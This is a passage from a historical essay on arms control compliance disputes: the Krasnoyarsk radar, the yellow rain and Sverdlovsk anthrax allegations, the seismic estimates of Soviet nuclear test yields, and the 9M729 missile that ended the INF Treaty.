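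Soviet officials also accused the United States of violating the treaty with new phased-array radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. The charge had some basis in Article VI(b), which required such radars to be on the edge of a party's own territory. The United States had operated warning radars at both places since before the treaty and regarded the new ones as permitted replacements. Pike and Rich had also questioned two radars under construction in Georgia and Texas, whose wide field of view covered large parts of the continental United States. In October 1985 the Soviet Union offered to halt work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States gave up Thule and Fylingdales. The Reagan administration refused because it considered its own radars lawful and the Soviet one a violation.

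### Whether to declare a material breach

Reagan had called the radar a violation since 1984. In 1988, with a five-yearly review of the treaty due by October, his advisers debated whether to go further and call it a material breach. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* show that they were divided when they met on 6 July.

Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, wanted the declaration. He said the radar was "militarily at the heart of the Treaty" and that if Reagan did not act on it, no future president would. Attorney General Edwin Meese dismissed the halt in construction, comparing the Soviet Union to a burglar who climbs in through a window and back out but has still committed a crime. William Burns, who was to lead the American delegation to the review, thought the threat of a declaration would give him some leverage.

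The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were opposed. General Robert Herres, speaking for the Chiefs, said there could be no material breach until the radar was transmitting, because nobody could know its characteristics before then. Most of the other agencies answered that the construction done so far had already used up some of the warning time the rule was supposed to guarantee. Herres also feared the Soviet Union might tear the radar down and then press the United States to tear down its radars at Thule and Fylingdales.

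Max Kampelman, a State Department ambassador, said that "material breach" were magic words that signalled an intention to withdraw, which he believed nobody wanted. Paul Nitze expected the Soviet Union to respond to the phrase by using the Vienna Convention's dispute procedures to tie the United States up for years. He saw no benefit in using it, since the United States could already take proportionate measures without it. William Graham, Reagan's science adviser, was the only person at the meeting who objected to the treaty itself, which he thought constrained the United States much more than the Soviet Union.

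The National Security Council staff advised against a declaration. *Memorandum From William Heiser, William Tobey, and Robert Linhard* pointed out that nothing at the site had changed and that the government had no response ready if asked what it would do about the breach. It also warned that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs might have to tell Congress that the Chiefs did not consider the radar militarily significant in its current state. The three officials admitted that much of their reasoning was political.

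Reagan took their advice. *National Security Decision Directive 312*, published by the State Department Office of the Historian, required American negotiators to warn that the United States would have to consider declaring a material breach, and that it could conclude no new agreement on strategic or space weapons while the radar stood. It also required the Pentagon to list possible responses by November. The review ended in August without a settlement, and the question of declaring a material breach was still open two days before Reagan left office. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reproduces his diary entry for that day, 18 January 1989: "We do not have time to change that to a 'Material Breach.'"

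The threat may still have had some effect. Later in July 1988, the Soviet Union offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* suggested that the offer was a reaction to a recommendation by Reagan's advisers that he declare a material breach. The minutes record a disagreement but no such recommendation, so if the newspaper was right about the motive, the Soviets were reacting to a decision the United States had not made.

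### What Soviet officials knew

The Soviet government approved the radar in September 1979 as part of a new early-warning network. According to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), it hoped to get around the treaty by classifying the radar as a space-surveillance station. The label was partly true, because the radar would also have tracked satellites. But the radar was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala, and Podvig concludes that the treaty's rules for such radars applied to it.

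Two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, later described how their government chose the site. In Krepon's summary of their account, building at a lawful site such as Norilsk, in the far north, would have meant brutal weather and no infrastructure. Defence minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff tipped the decision towards the inland site, mainly because of cost. Bunn notes that covering the same gap from north-eastern Siberia might have taken two radars instead of one. Podvig doubts that the gap mattered much, because the only American missiles that could have come through it were on submarines in the Pacific and were unsuited to a disarming first strike.

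Some Soviet officials admitted the violation in private well before their government did in public. Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote on 24 December 1986 that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b), because it faced inward across Soviet territory. The National Security Archive has published a translation of the note. In November 1987 the five senior officials who handled arms control proposed to keep seeking American concessions in return for action on the radar. Viktor Karpov, the Foreign Ministry's chief arms control expert, was still telling reporters in July 1988 that the radar was for tracking "space objects".

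Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze gave up this position in September 1989, when he told Secretary of State James Baker at a meeting in Wyoming that the facility was an early-warning radar built where it was for convenience and economy. He agreed to dismantle it without conditions. In October he told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an open violation of the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. He also said the leadership had needed four years to sort it out. Hoffman finds this dubious, since Shevardnadze had signed the November 1987 proposal himself.

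The admission confirmed what most outside experts already believed about the violation. It did not support the more alarming charge that the Soviet Union was preparing to defend its whole territory, which the first Bush administration repeated as late as February 1990. That suspicion had some basis, since Soviet documents examined in Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* show that in 1978 the government approved work on a system to protect "main administrative centers and military objects". In July 1985 it ordered research that would make a multi-layered missile defence possible by 1995 if necessary. But the 1985 order did not commit the government to deploying anything, and it came almost six years after the decision to build the radar.

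### Why the treaty survived, and why it ended

The radar gave the Soviet Union very little advantage before the United States found it. Even in 1988, American intelligence thought it would take three or four years to make the radar work, and a fixed building of that size could not be hidden or moved. The United States could therefore spend years on diplomacy at little risk, which it could not have done if the violation had brought a quick and decisive advantage.

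Both governments also wanted to keep the treaty. Soviet leaders valued it as a restraint on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to develop missile defences. They had long held that neither side could safely cut its offensive forces without limits on defences. Most of Reagan's advisers were angry about the radar but did not want to leave the treaty over it.

The United States gave the Soviet Union a reason to correct the violation by leaving the ABM Treaty in place but refusing to conclude new agreements, including the treaty reducing strategic weapons that Gorbachev wanted. Bunn argues that if the United States had repudiated the ABM Treaty, as many in the administration recommended, the Soviet Union would have had no incentive to dismantle the radar. This is plausible, but the United States was also lucky that the Soviet leadership changed. The leaders who approved the radar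 in 1979 might have resisted the same pressure for much longer.

The dispute over missile defence outlasted the radar. In 1985 the Reagan administration had adopted a new reading of the treaty that would have allowed it to develop and test space-based defences. Nearly all the Americans who had negotiated the treaty objected. In 1999 the Clinton administration, which wanted to amend the treaty, offered to help Russia complete a Krasnoyarsk-type radar at Mishelevka, near Irkutsk. Russia did not agree to an amendment. President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2002 to be free of its limits, long after the Krasnoyarsk violation had been settled. His administration then installed interceptors in Alaska and California.

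## Yellow rain, Sverdlovsk and Soviet nuclear test yields

During the radar dispute, the United States also accused the Soviet Union of supplying poison for wars in Asia, of causing an anthrax outbreak through an accident at a military laboratory, and of testing nuclear weapons above an agreed limit. The poison charge was almost certainly false and the anthrax charge was true. The testing charge came mostly from misreading seismographs.

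### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, said in West Berlin that the Soviet Union had supplied its allies in Laos and Cambodia with mycotoxins, poisons that moulds produce. If he was right, the Soviet Union had broken the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making or transferring toxins as weapons.

The yellow rain allegations began with refugees from the Hmong, a highland people whose men the CIA had recruited to fight in Laos. They fled to camps in Thailand after 1975. Many described aircraft releasing a yellow liquid that fell like rain and caused vomiting, bleeding and death, and some handed over leaves with yellow spots. In 1981 a University of Minnesota laboratory reported finding trichothecenes, a family of mould toxins, in a sample from an alleged attack. Tucker (2001) reports in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* that American intelligence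 agencies admitted in February 1982 that they lacked scientific proof of the Soviet role but called the case "thoroughly convincing".

A month earlier, a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, had examined one of the yellow samples under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reports that laboratories in several countries eventually examined at least 100 samples with the same result. American officials, one of whom called the substance a "very clever, clever mixture", replied that the poison's makers had added the pollen to carry toxin into the lungs.

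Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, doubted this and helped convene a workshop of government and university experts in April 1983. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, had found that the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots, even on the same leaf, contained the same mixture. A weapon made in a Soviet factory would be unlikely to vary like that. As the workshop ended, Meselson and a colleague telephoned Thomas Seeley, a zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, and he recognised the spots as bee droppings from their description. The pollen grains in one sample were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them.

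Entomologists did not yet know whether enough tropical honeybees defecated at once for a witness to mistake it for spraying. In March 1984 Meselson, Seeley and a Thai bee expert watched this happen near Chiang Mai. The shower lasted several minutes and left hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more, and the bees flew too high to be easily seen. In 1976 some villagers in the Chinese province of Jiangsu had mistaken such showers for poison from aircraft.

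The toxin evidence was also weak. A US Army laboratory found no trichothecenes in 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks. Porton Down found none in about 70 samples, and Swedish and French defence laboratories also found none. The Army laboratory and Porton Down tested portions of the sample in which the Minnesota laboratory had reported its highest level, 143 parts per million of one toxin, and neither could confirm the result. The Minnesota laboratory had worked with substantial amounts of the same toxins for years, so traces in its equipment may have contaminated the samples. A 1987 report from the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center listed positive results for 24 of 146 people tested as controls, and concluded that the blood and urine results were not evidence of an attack.

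The interviews were also weak. Early interviewers had asked leading questions and let Hmong interpreters choose people who claimed to have seen attacks. A joint State and Defense Department team rechecked the accounts from 1983 to 1986. One man who had described seeing attacks "with his own eyes" now said that others had told him about them. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly taken place had never seen one. In November 1985 the team cabled Washington that its information was too "incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions. The government did not publish this finding. It had included the charge in the president's first report on Soviet noncompliance in 1984 and was still repeating it in 1987, according to *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987).

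Tucker sets out how defenders of the charge answer most of this. They argue that the toxins had broken down before the other laboratories tested for them, and a US Navy researcher found that trichothecenes disappear from leaf surfaces in less than a week. Meselson and Robinson reply that the pure toxins are stable and that no experiment has shown them decaying under the laboratories' storage conditions. Minnesota's highest result also counts against the argument, because that sample was about seven months old when it reached the laboratory.

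The defenders also ask why bees that had made such flights for centuries alarmed people only where Soviet-backed armies were fighting rebels. Fear is a likely reason, because the Hmong were under real air attack. They also told their stories to officials who were looking for chemical weapons.

Three of the American analysts who had worked on the case still stood by it in 2001. Tucker considered the episode a mystery and raised the possibility that Vietnamese forces had used some other, unidentified chemical. The bee droppings do not rule that out. But nobody recovered a chemical munition from any of the roughly 400 alleged attacks, and CIA officers who questioned hundreds of Vietnamese soldiers learned of no such weapons. Meselson was a party to the dispute, but much of his later evidence comes from the US government's own declassified telegrams.

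### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million east of the Urals. When the news reached the West in 1980, American officials said that spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected livestock. Some facts supported their account. Anthrax had been present among the region's animals since before the revolution, and sheep and cattle had died of it south of the city that spring.

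Meselson at first found the Soviet account plausible. In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak came to the United States and described 96 cases, attributing 79 to eating bad meat and 17 to infection through the skin. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) acknowledge in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that those of them who heard the physicians thought their case was plausible but needed more evidence. Meselson had been seeking permission to bring independent scientists to Sverdlovsk since before 1986.

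He got it only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". The admission was important but not conclusive, because Yeltsin gave no details and the head of his own committee on biological and chemical disarmament later expressed doubt that the infection had come from the facility.

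Meselson's team arrived that June and returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers worked from a government list of 68 dead whose families were to receive compensation, along with gravestones, surviving autopsy notes and interviews with relatives. Russian pathologists who had done the autopsies published evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores, which made the Soviet explanation of contaminated meat much less likely.

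The team then tried to find out where each patient had been during the first week of April. Of the 66 patients for whom they could locate both a home and a workplace, 57 had spent their days in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city, and three others lived in it. Five men who neither lived nor worked in the area had attended military reserve classes there, starting on Monday 2 April. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away.

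Weather records from the city's airport dated the release to 2 April, when the wind blew along this line for most of the day. It came from that direction in fewer than 2% of reports during the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days after the release. Some patients did not fall ill until May, but experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks. Doctors had estimated that anthrax takes two to six days to develop, but from very limited data.

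Meselson called the result "definitive proof" in The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, but it proved only where the spores came from, not what the laboratory was doing with them. Officials at the facility said they had been developing a vaccine, which the Biological Weapons Convention permits. The researchers estimated that the escaped spores had weighed less than a gram. Evidence of a weapons programme came chiefly from senior defectors whose accounts, Tucker notes, supported one another. UTMB, a medical school in Texas, attributes the release to a maintenance worker who removed an air filter that nobody replaced before production resumed.

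Anyone who judged the anthrax charge by the US government's record on yellow rain, or by the record of its leading critic, would have reached the wrong conclusion.

### How large were the Soviet tests?

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from conducting underground nuclear tests with yields above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Both governments said they would respect the limit from 1976, although the United States had not ratified the treaty. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the evidence was ambiguous and did not support a definitive conclusion, but that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

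The evidence was seismic. An underground explosion sends out P waves, which are waves of compression that travel through the body of the Earth. Seismologists convert their size at distant stations into a magnitude on a logarithmic scale, and then convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula based on explosions whose yield they know. For large explosions in Nevada, Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give

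log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95.

The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had a seismic magnitude of about 6.2, which in Nevada would indicate a yield of about 630 kilotons. But the rock deep beneath the Nevada test site is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits P waves well. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude there, and analysts must subtract the difference, called the bias, before they use the Nevada formula.

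Because the scale is logarithmic, a small bias in magnitude causes a large error in the estimated yield. In the formula, magnitude rises by 0.8 for each tenfold increase in yield, so ignoring a bias of *b* multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(*b*/0.8).

| Bias subtracted | Overestimate if ignored | Yield of a magnitude 6.2 test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 630 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 1.8 times | 355 kilotons |
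| 0.35 | 2.7 times | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 3.7 times | 173 kilotons |

(With a slope of 0.75 instead of 0.8, a bias of 0.35 would inflate the yield 2.9 times.)

The US government accepted in 1977 that a bias existed but set it at 0.2, which Evernden and Marsh considered much too low. They checked it using surface waves, which largely avoid the hot rock. For 33 Soviet tests, the uncorrected P waves gave yields three to four times as large as the surface waves did. The two methods agreed if the bias was about 0.35 at Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet site in the Arctic, and 0.45 in Kazakhstan. P-wave travel times also pointed to 0.45 for Kazakhstan.

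Critics of the Soviet Union suspected that the correction was made for political reasons. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* accused the Carter administration of adopting it to avoid a confrontation, so that tests once estimated at 300 kilotons now passed as legal. A Pentagon chart seemed to support the suspicion. It showed the yields of the largest tests in Kazakhstan doubling between 1978 and 1979, and Senator Jesse Helms and others inferred that the Soviets had learned of the new formula and exploited it. But the Federation of American Scientists cited a fuller chart, by the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden, that showed yields rising in steps from 1976. The Soviets had moved their larger tests from the Arctic to a site near the city of Semipalatinsk, and they may have raised the yields gradually to see how much the ground shook.

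Even with the right bias correction, individual estimates contain random errors. If a country tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about half its tests will appear to exceed it. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, and that about as many American tests did when analysts applied the same methods. It concluded that the Soviet pattern was consistent with compliance. Scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had reached a similar view years earlier. These findings did not rule out the possibility that some Soviet tests slightly exceeded the limit. Evernden and Marsh's best estimates for the five largest tests averaged 175 kilotons. They attributed the excess to errors in the method and added that an extra 25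 kilotons would have given the Soviets no technical advantage.

An explosion of known yield at the Soviet site would have reduced the uncertainty. For this purpose, the treaty required each side to disclose the yields of two past or future tests from each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The Reagan administration would not ratify a treaty it considered unverifiable, and it also feared that the Soviets might falsify the figures.

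The two governments got around this in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear test at the other's site. The American method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole beside the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the rate at which it shortened gave the yield to within a factor of about 1.3. Seismic stations recorded the same explosions, so analysts could compare the magnitude with a yield they had measured themselves. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) says the experiment's success led to the treaty's ratification in December 1990.

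American officials could have resolved the yellow rain dispute first, because they had held samples since 1979 and needed only to examine them under a microscope and have a second laboratory test them. Resolving the other two disputes required access that Moscow controlled. Independent scientists reached Sverdlovsk thirteen years after the deaths there, and the US government measured a Soviet nuclear test on site fourteen years after the two countries signed the treaty limiting test yields.

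## The 9M729 missile and the end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 gave the United States the kind of access to Soviet sites that it had lacked in the disputes over anthrax and nuclear tests. Each country's inspectors could visit the other's missile bases at short notice, but this right expired in 2001, after thirteen years. When Russia began testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, later that decade, the United States again had to judge compliance from a distance.

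### What the treaty banned

The two countries gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. The ban covered ballistic missiles, which follow an arc, and cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft. Missiles launched from ships or planes remained legal. Engineers could test these from land, over any distance, if they used a fixed launcher built only for tests. This exception did not apply to any missile meant for "use in a ground-based mode", according to the treaty's text in Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987).

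The treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance its owner had tested it to, but a new cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. A ground-launched cruise missile that could fly 2,000 km was therefore illegal even if its owner never flew it further than 400 km.

### One missile, two kinds of flight

The United States did not publicly explain how Russia had broken these rules until 30 November 2018, when Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, briefed the press. In his statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, he said that Russia had probably begun developing the 9M729 by the mid-2000s. According to Coats, Russia first flew the missile "well over" 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for sea- or air-launched missiles. It then flew the same missile less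 than 500 km from a mobile launcher, as if it were a legal short-range weapon. Together, the tests gave Russia a long-range missile that it could fire from a truck.

Either set of flights would have looked lawful by itself, so the American case depended on showing that both used the same missile. Coats believed Russia had planned the tests this way and counted on other, legal cruise missiles flying from the same site to provide cover.

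The design of the tests helps explain why the United States took so long to reach a finding. Rose Gottemoeller, then an under secretary of state, told Congress in 2015 that American intelligence had seen the first tests in 2008 but had no reason to think the missile was illegal. Russia could have been developing a weapon for ships or aircraft, and analysts learned only later in the series that it was for ground launch. According to the Congressional Research Service, some senators asked whether the Obama administration had kept quiet to protect New START, which the Senate was debating in 2010. The administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and briefed NATO in January 2014.

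### What secrecy cost

When the United States made its accusation public in July 2014, it withheld even the missile's name, but it gave Russia more information than it gave the public. According to an account of the American case in The Moscow Times (2019), American officials raised the matter more than thirty times and gave Russia the coordinates and dates of tests, the names of the companies that built the missile, and the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis.

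The United States held back the measurements behind its finding. The Diplomat suggested that proving the two sets of flights used the same missile would take advanced methods such as intercepting telemetry, the data a missile radios to its engineers in flight. Coats said that Russian officials kept demanding more information to find out how the United States had detected the violation. That was a good reason to protect the measurements, but a weaker one for keeping the missile's name secret for more than three years.

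Without the missile's name, outside experts had to guess which one it was, and some guessed wrong. The day after the accusation, the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014) pointed to the R-500, a different cruise missile that Russia fired from its Iskander launchers. Others thought that Russia had tested a naval missile from the wrong kind of launcher, which would have been a much more forgivable offence. American officials responded by ruling out one theory after another. Hans Kristensen, who had written the federation's article, later reported, citing two of them, that the violation was not the R-500, not a naval or air-launched missile on a ground launcher, and not a technical mistake. Even so, in February 2017 Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told The Moscow Times (2017) he was fairly confident that it was not "a blatant,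 deliberate violation".

The arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis had already argued from open sources, in Arms Control Wonk in October 2015, that the missile was the 9M729. Christopher Ford of the National Security Council confirmed the name in a speech on 29 November 2017, as recorded in CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* (2017). According to Coats, Russia then stopped denying that the missile existed and began saying that it could not fly far enough to break the treaty. The disclosure forced Russia to make a more specific claim, which outsiders had some chance of testing.

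Secrecy may also have delayed the allies' agreement that Russia had violated the treaty. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general said only that a Russian violation was "the most plausible assessment". On 4 December, after more American briefings, the alliance's foreign ministers declared that the 9M729 violated the treaty and that Russia was in material breach. President Trump had already announced on 20 October that the United States would leave. Coats's explanation came almost six weeks after that announcement, so the public learned the details too late to influence the decision.

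### The commission and the missile show

The treaty's Special Verification Commission, which existed to address such disputes, had to meet if either side asked, but it had not met since 2000. The United States convened it in Geneva in November 2016. Officials from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also took part, since their countries, like Russia, had inherited the Soviet Union's obligations. The United States and Russia set out their complaints but resolved nothing. At a second meeting, in December 2017, all the parties agreed that the treaty was important, and Russia denied ever testing the 9M729 to a prohibited range.

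The commission could make Russia attend, but it could not make Russia open a test range or hand over flight data, and it had no power to rule on who was right. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States could have listed the suspicious tests, Russia could have produced its own data on them, and experts from both sides could have reviewed the results together. This process required Russia to admit that the tests had taken place. Coats said that Russia never answered questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher.

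At a final meeting in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not fly to a banned range. In return, it wanted the Americans to show that their missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that an inspection would not allow the United States to "confirm the distance that missile can travel".

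On 23 January, Russia displayed the 9M729's canister and launcher near Moscow for the press and foreign military attachés. Russia said the missile was about half a metre longer than an accepted missile, the 9M728 (the Russian designation of the R-500), because it held a larger warhead and better guidance. It gave the range as 480 km. No officials from the United States or other NATO countries attended. They called the event a publicity exercise and pointed out that looking at a canister on the ground does not show how far the missile flies.

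They were right about the canister. A demonstration flight would not have helped much either, since any cruise missile can fly a short distance with less fuel. For the same reason, Russia's claim that the missile had flown less than 480 km at full range in September 2017 proved little. But the size of a missile's fuel tank limits its range, and inspectors could have measured the tank if Russia had let them open the missile. The Americans might have tested Russia's offer by asking for that. Instead they insisted that Russia destroy the missiles, which it could hardly do without admitting guilt.

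### Russia's countercharges

Russia in turn accused the United States of three violations. The most serious concerned Aegis Ashore, a land-based version of a naval missile defence system, which the United States had installed in Romania and was building in Poland. It uses the Mk-41 launcher, which on warships can also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles with ranges far above 500 km. American officials replied that the land-based version lacked the software, fire-control hardware and other equipment needed to launch a Tomahawk.

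The United States had the better case on the treaty's wording, because the ban applied to launchers for ground-launched cruise missiles, and the Tomahawk of that time was a naval weapon. But Russia had to take the difference in software on trust, since nobody could see it from outside. Earlier treaties had required visible differences between similar systems with different purposes, and the Congressional Research Service thought that giving Russia some extra assurance might help politically. Later events made Russia's worry look more reasonable. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, describes Typhon, a US Army system that can launch Tomahawks from land using a variant of the Mk-41. Typhon shows that the basic design could be adapted for this purpose, though not that the launchers in Romania could do the same.

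The second charge was weak. The United States tests its missile defences by shooting at target rockets, some of which use old missile motors and fly about 1,000 km. The treaty expressly allowed researchers to use booster rockets to test something other than the boosters themselves, within limits on their number and location. The targets had never carried warheads.

The third charge, about armed drones, had more support in the treaty's text than American officials acknowledged. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays up by aerodynamic lift, and it banned ground-launched cruise missiles that deliver weapons. A Predator-type drone seems to fit that description. The United States answered that a drone returns after its mission and takes off like an aeroplane, without a launcher. That is a sensible reading of what the negotiators intended in 1987,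 but the definition does not require a cruise missile to be destroyed in use. The commission could have settled the question with an agreed statement.

Even if all three charges had been sound, they would not have made the 9M729 legal. They helped Russia because outsiders who could not examine either side's evidence heard two governments accusing each other. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2019) called the Aegis Ashore charge false and an attempt to deflect blame.

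### What outsiders could work out

Nobody outside the intelligence agencies could check the test flights that Coats described. But once Russia had given the missile's dimensions, outsiders could estimate how much fuel would fit inside. The missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann did this in The Insider's *With neighbors like these*, written after August 2025, using mostly Russian figures available since 2019.

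Hoffmann started from a missile length of 6.73 metres and a diameter of 51.3 cm. After allowing for the wings, which fold into the body, and setting aside a tenth of the space for structure and plumbing, he estimated that the tank held 433 litres. That volume of a dense missile fuel, at 0.94 kg per litre, would weigh about 407 kg. Related missiles use an engine with a maximum thrust of about 449 kilograms-force, which burns 0.7 kg of fuel an hour for each kilogram-force, or 314 kg an hour at full thrust. Cruising at 800 km/h should take roughly 60% of full thrust, or 188 kg an hour, so the fuel would last 2.16 hours and the missile would fly about 1,728 km.

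Several of these inputs are guesses, but changing them one at a time does not bring the range anywhere near 500 km.

| Change to Hoffmann's estimate | Range |
|---|---|
| None | 1,728 km |
| Ordinary kerosene (0.8 kg per litre) | about 1,470 km |
| Fuel use at full thrust throughout | about 1,040 km |
| A tank half as large | about 860 km |

The missile would need 118 kg of fuel to fly 500 km, less than a third of the estimated tank's capacity. Hoffmann concludes that Russia's account requires a "comically small" tank for a missile of this size.

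If the extra half metre of the 9M729 held only fuel, the same arithmetic would give the shorter 9M728 a range of roughly 1,300 km, yet the United States never accused Russia over that missile. Hoffmann partly acknowledges this difficulty. Either the 9M728 was also illegal, as he suspects, or the method overestimates the range of this family of missiles. The calculation is good evidence that the 9M729 could fly farther than the treaty allowed, but it cannot confirm the observed flights on which the American charge also rested.

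Other published figures deserve some caution. CSIS's *9M729 (SSC-8)* and many articles give the missile a range of 2,500 km. According to the CSIS footnote, the number comes from a June 2017 US Air Force intelligence report, and a corrected edition of the report left out the ground-launched version.

### The missile in Ukraine

After the treaty ended, Putin said Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO rejected the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In October 2020 Putin proposed mutual inspections, in which Russia would show it had no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and the United States would open its Aegis Ashore sites. By early 2022 the United States was willing to discuss such measures, but it broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine. On 4 August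 2025 Russia ended its moratorium, citing the arrival of Typhon launchers in the Philippines and Australia.

Less than three weeks later, according to Ukrainian officials, Russia began firing the 9M729 at Ukraine. Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) reported 23 launches between 21 August and the end of October, and two earlier ones in 2022. A military source told Reuters that one missile had flown more than 1,200 km on 5 October. Reuters also examined photographs of wreckage from Lapaiivka, a village over 600 km from Russian territory where an attack that day had killed four people. Two fragments were marked 9M729, and Lewis found that the engine and other parts matched what he expected of the missile.

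Ukraine was asking the United States for Tomahawks at the time, so it had an interest in publicising these attacks. The source of the 1,200 km figure is anonymous, and The War Zone's *Russia's Treaty-Busting Screwdriver Cruise Missile Used Against Ukraine* (2025) cautioned that the missile's use was not yet certain. The wreckage is stronger evidence. If the missile was fired from Russian territory, it flew at least 120 km beyond its declared range. Russia might have improved the missile after the treaty ended in 2019, but it is simpler to suppose that the 9M729 could always fly this far. William Alberque, an analyst at the Pacific Forum, called on experts who had doubted the American accusation to apologise.

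Coats's account, Hoffmann's calculations and the debris from Lapaiivka leave little reason to doubt that Russia broke the treaty. But most of the evidence that outsiders can examine appeared after the United States had decided to leave, and the debris appeared six years after the treaty had lapsed.

### Russia's violation or China's missiles?

The United States suspended its obligations on 2 February 2019, Russia did the same, and the treaty ended on 2 August. American officials blamed the violation. The Russian academic Chekov (2024) argues in *Five Years without the INF Treaty* that the main reason was China, which had never joined the treaty and had built its missile force largely from weapons that the treaty barred the United States and Russia from having. China's DF-21D can hit ships about 1,550 km away, and its DF-26 can reach the American base on Guam.

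Many American statements support the view that China was also a reason for leaving the treaty. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, called the treaty "problematic" in 2017 because it limited the response to China's missiles, and his successor said that it put the United States at an unfair disadvantage. Trump (2018), in *Remarks in an Exchange With Reporters in Elko, Nevada*, first gave Russia's cheating as the reason for leaving. Asked whether the United States would now build missiles banned by the treaty, he said that it would have to unless Russia and China both agreed not to. Three days later John Bolton, the national security adviser, told reporters in Moscow that the treaty was "outmoded, being violated, and being ignored by other countries". The Baker Institute ranked China as equal in importance to Russia's breach.

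The military argument was less settled than these remarks suggest. General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, testified in March 2017 that the United States could meet all its current military requirements within the treaty, since it could strike the same targets from ships and aircraft. He added that ground-based missiles would give more flexibility. Chekov takes this flexibility to be the real motive for leaving, but one sentence from an officer who was defending the treaty is weak evidence for that. No Asian ally had offered to host the new missiles, and Japan called the withdrawal "undesirable". Krepon noted that the China argument was new in Washington, where officials had made this complaint less than the Russians had. He attributed the decision to a deep distrust of treaties.

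The timing also suggests that the violation alone was not enough to make the United States withdraw. The United States had known about the missile for years. In December 2017, a year after Russia began deploying it, the Trump administration reaffirmed its support for the treaty and announced a strategy of diplomacy, economic sanctions and research on an American missile to bring Russia back into compliance. Ten months later it decided to leave. The American finding against Russia had not changed, but Bolton, a longtime critic of the treaty, had joined the administration. Reif (2018), in *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty*, saw Bolton's strong influence in the decision, which seemed to have been made quickly, and found it unclear how much of the earlier strategy the administration had carried out.

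Unlike the unfinished radar at Krasnoyarsk, the 9M729 was already in service with Russian battalions, which could move and hide their launchers. But Jim Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, had said in 2017 that the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage", so the danger alone did not force the United States to leave the treaty.

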